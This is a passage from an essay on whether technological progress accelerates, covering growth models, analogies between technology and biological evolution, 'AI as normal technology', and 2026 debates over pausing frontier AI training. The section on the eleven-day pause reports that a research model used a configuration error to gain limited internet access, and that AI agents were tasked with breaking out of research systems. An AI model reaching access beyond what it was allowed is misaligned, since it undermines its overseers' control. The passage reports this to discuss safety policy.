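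All this work relies on uncertain ancient data. Estimates of the world population in AD 1 range from about 170 million to more than 300 million, and those for earlier dates are little better than guesses. Ben Garfinkel reviewed the evidence in 2020 and argued that it can't distinguish smooth acceleration from a few separate jumps.

Robin Hanson favours a model with jumps, and in a 2000 paper he described the world economy as a series of exponential periods. It doubled about every 230,000 years when people lived by hunting, about every 900 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years in the industrial period. Each change made growth roughly 60 to 250 times as fast, and another of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson considered this only weak evidence that a new period might begin within a century, which seems right, since he had data on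 just two changes.

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built the most careful version of the smooth model in 2020. He fitted it to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and included random shocks, so it produced a range of possible futures instead of one curve. The median year in which output reached infinity was 2047. Roodman did not take this literally. He thought it showed that an economy whose output feeds back into its own growth is unstable. When he added natural resources that could run out, the economy could collapse instead of exploding.

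Growth since the 1970s doesn't fit the model well. World output grew by nearly 5 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973, and has mostly grown by 3 to 4 per cent since. If larger economies grew faster, today's should be growing faster than any before it. Growth has likely slowed because extra output no longer leads to extra people to have ideas, which is also why von Foerster's formula failed.

Machines could restore that loop if they did the research, because extra output could pay for more machines, and there is no reason to expect companies to stop adding them as they become richer. The long-run data are best used to support this conditional argument. They make very fast growth more believable if machines can replace people in research and production, but they provide no evidence that machines can.

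### The slowdown since 1970

Robert Gordon's *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) makes the most thorough case that progress has slowed. Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that the century after 1870 was unique. An American born in the 1880s who died in the 1960s saw electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and computers arrive. Homes gained running water and indoor toilets. Most of these changes could happen only once, since a house that already has a toilet gains much less from a better one.

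American output per hour grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970, and by 1.6 per cent from 1970 to 2014. Part of any such growth comes from better-educated workers and more machinery. What remains is the usual measure of innovation, and it slowed more sharply:

| Period | Yearly growth left after counting education and machinery |
|---|---|
| 1920–70 | 1.9% |
| 1970–94 | 0.6% |
| 1994–2004 | 1.0% |
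| 2004–14 | 0.4% |

Computers and the internet account for the brief recovery after 1994. Critics rightly reply that these statistics miss much of what people gain from free services such as search engines and online maps. But as Gordon points out, they also missed much of the benefit of antibiotics and clean water, so the error would need to have grown a great deal to explain the slowdown.

Gordon's forecast may be too gloomy. He expected output per hour to grow by only 1.2 per cent a year from 2015 to 2040, and in 2025 it grew by 2.2 per cent. But his figures are very hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's. If the pace of progress had doubled every decade since 2000, it would now be about six times as fast, and the statistics on output per hour show nothing like that. AI may yet speed up growth enormously, but that would break with the trend of the past half-century.

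## Does technology evolve? Objections from biology and history

People compared machines with living species long before anyone charted accelerating progress. Samuel Butler, later a novelist, was farming sheep in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. He published a dialogue about it in a Christchurch newspaper in late 1862, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machine evolution. In June 1863 he sent the same paper a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". It traced "mechanical life" from the lever and the wedge to the engines of the largest steamship of the day. It also suggested that people were creating their own successors and would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

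Butler expected the machines to treat people fairly well, because they would need people to build, feed and repair them. But he ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and it is hard to tell how much of the letter is a joke.

He took the idea further in a satirical novel, *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that destroyed its newer machines after a scholar warned that they would take over. The scholar considers the objection that machines can't breed because people have to make them. He replies that red clover can't breed either unless bumblebees carry its pollen, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. He adds that perhaps only some machines would be fertile and the rest would do other work, as most ants and bees do.

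On this account, people help machines reproduce, as bees do for flowers, so machines cannot do without them. Butler wrote in his letter that machines would depend on people for the survival of their species until their own reproductive organs had developed in ways that hardly anyone could yet imagine. He also included the opposing case in the novel, where a second scholar argues that machines do not compete with people because they are extra limbs, as a spade is a longer forearm.

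### Technologies made of other technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur argued in *The Nature of Technology* (2009) that technology evolves by combining existing technologies into new ones. A jet engine combines a compressor, a combustion chamber and a turbine, and can itself become part of something else. The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of parts. Ten parts make 45 possible pairs, 100 make 4,950 and 1,000 make nearly half a million. Most of those pairs are useless, and somebody has to find the useful ones.

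Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak tested the mechanism in 2006 with a program that wired simple logic circuits together at random. When a new circuit met a need on a list, the program added it to the stock of parts. In some runs, the program produced a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers within 250,000 steps. There are more than 10^177,000 possible circuits with that many inputs and outputs, so blind search would never have found it. The program found it only by building on simpler circuits that were useful in themselves.

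However, Arthur and Polak wrote the list of needs, and a different list would have produced different circuits. Outside the computer, customers, armies and governments decide what is needed.

Kevin Kelly leaves less room for that in *What Technology Wants* (2010). Although he had criticised Kurzweil's milestone chart, he thinks technology as a whole continues the evolution of life and has "wants", by which he means tendencies like a plant's leaning towards the light. Two of these are towards greater complexity and diversity. His best evidence is that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases. Kelly concludes that once the necessary parts exist, the general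 form of an invention is close to inevitable and people choose only the details.

The list shows that individual inventors are replaceable, but it shows much less about whole societies, because rival inventors usually read the same journals and hoped to sell to the same customers. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, yet nobody there is known to have built a cart, probably because there were no horses or oxen to pull one.

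### Rising complexity without a drive upward

If technology continues biological evolution, it matters whether biological evolution has a direction. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that it has none. Life began about as simple as a living thing can be, so there was room for change in only one direction. Even if species vary at random, some will become more complex, none can become much simpler than the first organisms, and the record for complexity will keep rising. Gould compared this to a drunk staggering along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. He always ends up in the gutter because the wall stops him from going far the other way.

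To illustrate the effect, suppose 1,024 species start at level 1, the minimum. In each period, half the species at each level move up one level and the other half move down one, except at level 1, where the other half stay.

| Periods | Most complex species | Commonest level | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 11 | 1 | 3.1 |

The record-holders progress steadily from level 1 to level 11, but the most common level is still the lowest, just as bacteria are still the most common organisms. The average rises more and more slowly, and would reach only about 5.6 after 40 periods. Random spreading can therefore explain a rising trend in complexity, but it would not make the trend speed up.

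If Gould is right, descendants should be simpler than their ancestors about as often as they are more complex, except near the minimum level of complexity. The biologist Daniel McShea found roughly this pattern when he compared the backbones of ancestors and descendants in several groups of mammals, including camels, whales and squirrels.

Other biologists think some trends are driven rather than random. In a 1997 review of *Full House*, Richard Dawkins pointed to arms races. Faster predators favour faster prey, which favour faster predators, so both can improve for a long time. Noel Heim and colleagues looked for a driven trend in the sizes of 17,208 genera of marine animals. They reported in 2015 that the average volume had grown about 150-fold over 542 million years, more than random drift from a small start could explain. Most of the increase came from larger-bodied groups branching into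 more genera. Size is not the same as complexity, and arms races often end when one side can't spare the resources for further improvements, but the 2015 study shows that random drift can't explain every trend in the history of life.

The pressure to improve is more obvious in technology than in biology, since people pay for better tools and engineers try to make them. Gould accepted this, and thought culture could progress in a way that living things do not, because people pass on what they have learned and combine ideas from different traditions. His argument therefore counts against putting cells and computers on one curve, as Kurzweil does, but has little force against the claim that computers improve.

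### Cornets, carpets and electric cars

Gould's friend and co-author Niles Eldredge studies trilobites and collects cornets, brass instruments that look like small trumpets. In 2007 he and Ilya Temkin applied biologists' methods for reconstructing family trees to cornets and to Baltic psalteries, a kind of zither. The history of cornets is well documented, so they could compare the trees with what had happened.

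Methods that treat shared features as a sign of shared ancestry did badly on cornets, because makers had copied features from one another and brought old ones back. If a Paris workshop copied a valve from Berlin, such a method would place the Paris cornet in the Berlin family, although everything else about it descended from earlier French instruments. Animals can't copy features from other species in this way, as a bat would if it took feathers from a bird. Nor can anyone revive an extinct species from drawings, as a maker can revive an old design.

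Electric cars made up about a third of the cars on American roads around 1900, but had almost disappeared by the 1930s. When they returned, they ran on lithium-ion batteries that companies had first sold for video cameras and laptops.

Researchers who study cultural evolution reply that borrowing is a matter of degree. In 2006 Mark Collard, Stephen Shennan and Jamshid Tehrani compared 21 sets of cultural data, such as the patterns on Turkmen carpets, with 21 sets of biological data. They used an index that is 1 when features fit a branching tree perfectly and 0 when they fit as badly as possible. The cultural data averaged 0.59 and the biological data 0.61. Bacteria evolve even though they also swap genes across species.

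That is a good answer for carpets, which weavers often learn to make from their mothers. I would not extend it to modern engineering, where anyone can read a rival's patent or take apart the rival's product.

The other difference is foresight. Natural selection can't favour an organ that will be useful only after several more changes, whereas an engineer can work for years on something that is still worse than what it will replace. Frank Whittle patented a jet engine in 1930 but didn't run one until 1937. But people can also improve tools they don't understand. In an experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019), chains of five people adjusted weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster, and each person saw some of the previous person's results. The wheels got faster along the chain, but the participants' understanding of why did not improve.

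Both differences make rapid progress easier in technology than in biology, since an improvement in one technology can spread to any other and designers can aim for improvements. They undermine the claim that one law governs technology and biology, but they are no reason to expect technology to slow down.

### Bicycles, microchips and other decisions

Other critics object that the language of evolution hides the people who make the decisions. In his 2000 essay "One-Half of a Manifesto", the computer scientist Jaron Lanier attacked the belief that computers would evolve into our successors by themselves. He thought this belief encouraged programmers to stop taking responsibility for what they build. He also pointed out that software had become slower and more bloated as chips got faster. That part of his case looks weaker now that AI writes most of the code at a company like Anthropic, but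 his point about responsibility doesn't depend on it.

Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker developed this approach, the social construction of technology, in a 1984 paper that used the bicycle as its main example. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled penny-farthing because it was fast and risky, while many women and older men considered it unsafe. The groups wanted different machines, and makers tried many designs for about 20 years. The penny-farthing looks like a primitive stage on the way to the modern bicycle only in hindsight. Racing cyclists saw no need for air-filled tyres, which were first introduced to reduce vibration, until riders using them started winning races.

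The case shows that "better" depends on who is judging. It is weaker evidence that the bicycle could have turned out very differently, because the air tyre was faster and more comfortable, and bicycles with air tyres and two equal wheels have dominated ever since.

Moore's law is a more useful case because it looks like a law of nature. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in the 1990s that it held partly because people in the industry believed it. A chip company that expected its rivals to double the number of transistors in two years had to invest enough to do the same. From the early 1990s the industry published roadmaps that set a date for each part of the process to be ready, so that the makers of lenses, chemicals and machines could aim for the same year.

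MacKenzie's account explains the regularity better than an evolutionary law does. But belief alone could not keep the trend going. Intel was years late with one generation of chips in the 2010s despite strong reasons to hurry, and the international roadmap ended in 2016. The account also doesn't mean that any one company could have relaxed. Each was free to miss the target, but would have lost customers to those that met it.

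### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species and instead compare it with electricity and the internet. They later stressed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

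Narayanan updated the argument in a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* He divides the effect of AI into four stages: better models, useful products, early adoption and the reorganisation of work. He argues that the last stage takes decades. When factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric motors and kept everything else the same, they gained little. It took 40 years to work out that electricity could be delivered wherever it was needed and to redesign factories to take advantage of this.

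He said the comparison with earlier technologies holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In a post that September, Narayanan said he did not think Anthropic's figures on automated research showed that this was close. Even if AI did every task that anyone could specify, he expected people to keep the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks. He thinks this human bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control, and that governments should regulate the closed loop that would remove it.

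*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, rejects the comparison with electricity. It predicts that a loop of recursive self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and produce systems that make Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of AI's limits irrelevant. Both sides therefore agree that such a loop would weaken the comparison, but they disagree about how likely it is, and history can't settle that because no earlier technology could do research.

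### Eleven days and six weeks

In late 2026 two leading companies chose to slow down. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, repaired the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI calls the pause "a real competitive cost" and asks for safety standards that would apply to every company.

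Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. In the passage reprinted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

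Outsiders can't easily check that. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts, and that the company released new models in November as usual. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic mentioned one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

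The delay will probably have little effect on when dangerous systems arrive. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model. The table compares the delay with two versions of a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to make later models more capable. Anthropic is trying the 14-day version, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days.

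| Measure | Median postponement |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60 to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low, and all of them are the middle of a very wide range. They also come from a group that expects an explosion, but the comparison makes sense even without that view. Research continues while a training run is delayed, so the run can start with better methods and make up most of the lost time. A waiting period, however, slows the feedback loop itself, and it matters more as the loop speeds up. A 14-day wait adds about 8 per cent to the time between models if a company needs six months to get from one to the next, but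 doubles it if the company needs two weeks.

### Whether competition leaves a choice

The companies had some freedom, because they made different choices under similar pressure. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August OpenAI paused some of its training, days after Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made slowing down unnecessary. By late November Anthropic was delaying a model and calling for a speed limit. An evolutionary law that worked through competition alone would not easily explain why the companies differed or why Anthropic changed its mind.

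A company's lead limits what it can achieve alone by waiting. If its closest rival is three months behind, somebody will have the technology within about three months of the original date, however long the company waits. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, and Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years. If both are right, even the whole American industry could not wait long enough by itself.

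The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-sided race in which, under some conditions, both sides would prefer to pause but each fears being the only one to do it. Suppose each side gets 10 if both pause, 4 if both race, 8 if it races alone and 0 if it pauses alone. A side should then expect to do better by pausing only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to pause as well. If racing alone were worth 14, each side would do better by racing, whatever it expected the other to do. A belief that the winner takes everything can therefore prevent an agreement that both sides would otherwise want.

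Trust also requires some way of checking. The New Indian Express compares AI with nuclear testing. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect, but not underground ones, which they often couldn't. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a July letter, reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. The letter describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. Within two days of Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had endorsed his call for slower progress. President Trump dismissed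 fear of AI as a hoax.

Amodei also hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices to attract staff and customers. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company has to stay near the front for this to work well, and that staying there pushes the others to go faster.

Scientists have jointly paused research at least once before. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on certain experiments that combined the DNA of different species. Researchers around the world did so until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following February. But few laboratories could do the work, little money depended on it yet, and the pause lasted only months. AI companies have far more to lose by waiting, so I think the precedent shows that a joint pause is possible, but not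 that it is likely.

### Good's argument without evolution

I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on the history of life having a direction or on a law that covers all technology. Even if Gould is right about bacteria and Temkin and Eldredge are right about cornets, the return to AI research could still be above 1.

People can decide whether to build machines that design machines, how much computing power to give them and whether to stay involved in the process, but these choices can't change what would happen if the machines were built and left to run on their own.

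Evolution doesn't support the case for an explosion either. Technologies have contributed to their own production for thousands of years. People have long used iron tools to mine and work more iron, for example, but this caused no runaway because every round still needed miners and smiths. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) calls this kind of feedback "weak recursion" and says people confuse it with AI that controls its own development. Narayanan adds that research by AI might even slow down, because if everyone relies on the same few models, their ideas may become more alike. Both Arthur's combinations and Darwin's selection need variety.

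Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. At present it is a company in which people choose the goals and machines do a growing share of the work, so people still help machines reproduce, like the bees in Butler's analogy. Whether machines will continue to need people is an engineering question, and plants offer precedents for both answers, since red clover depends on bees for pollination while most grasses need only the wind.
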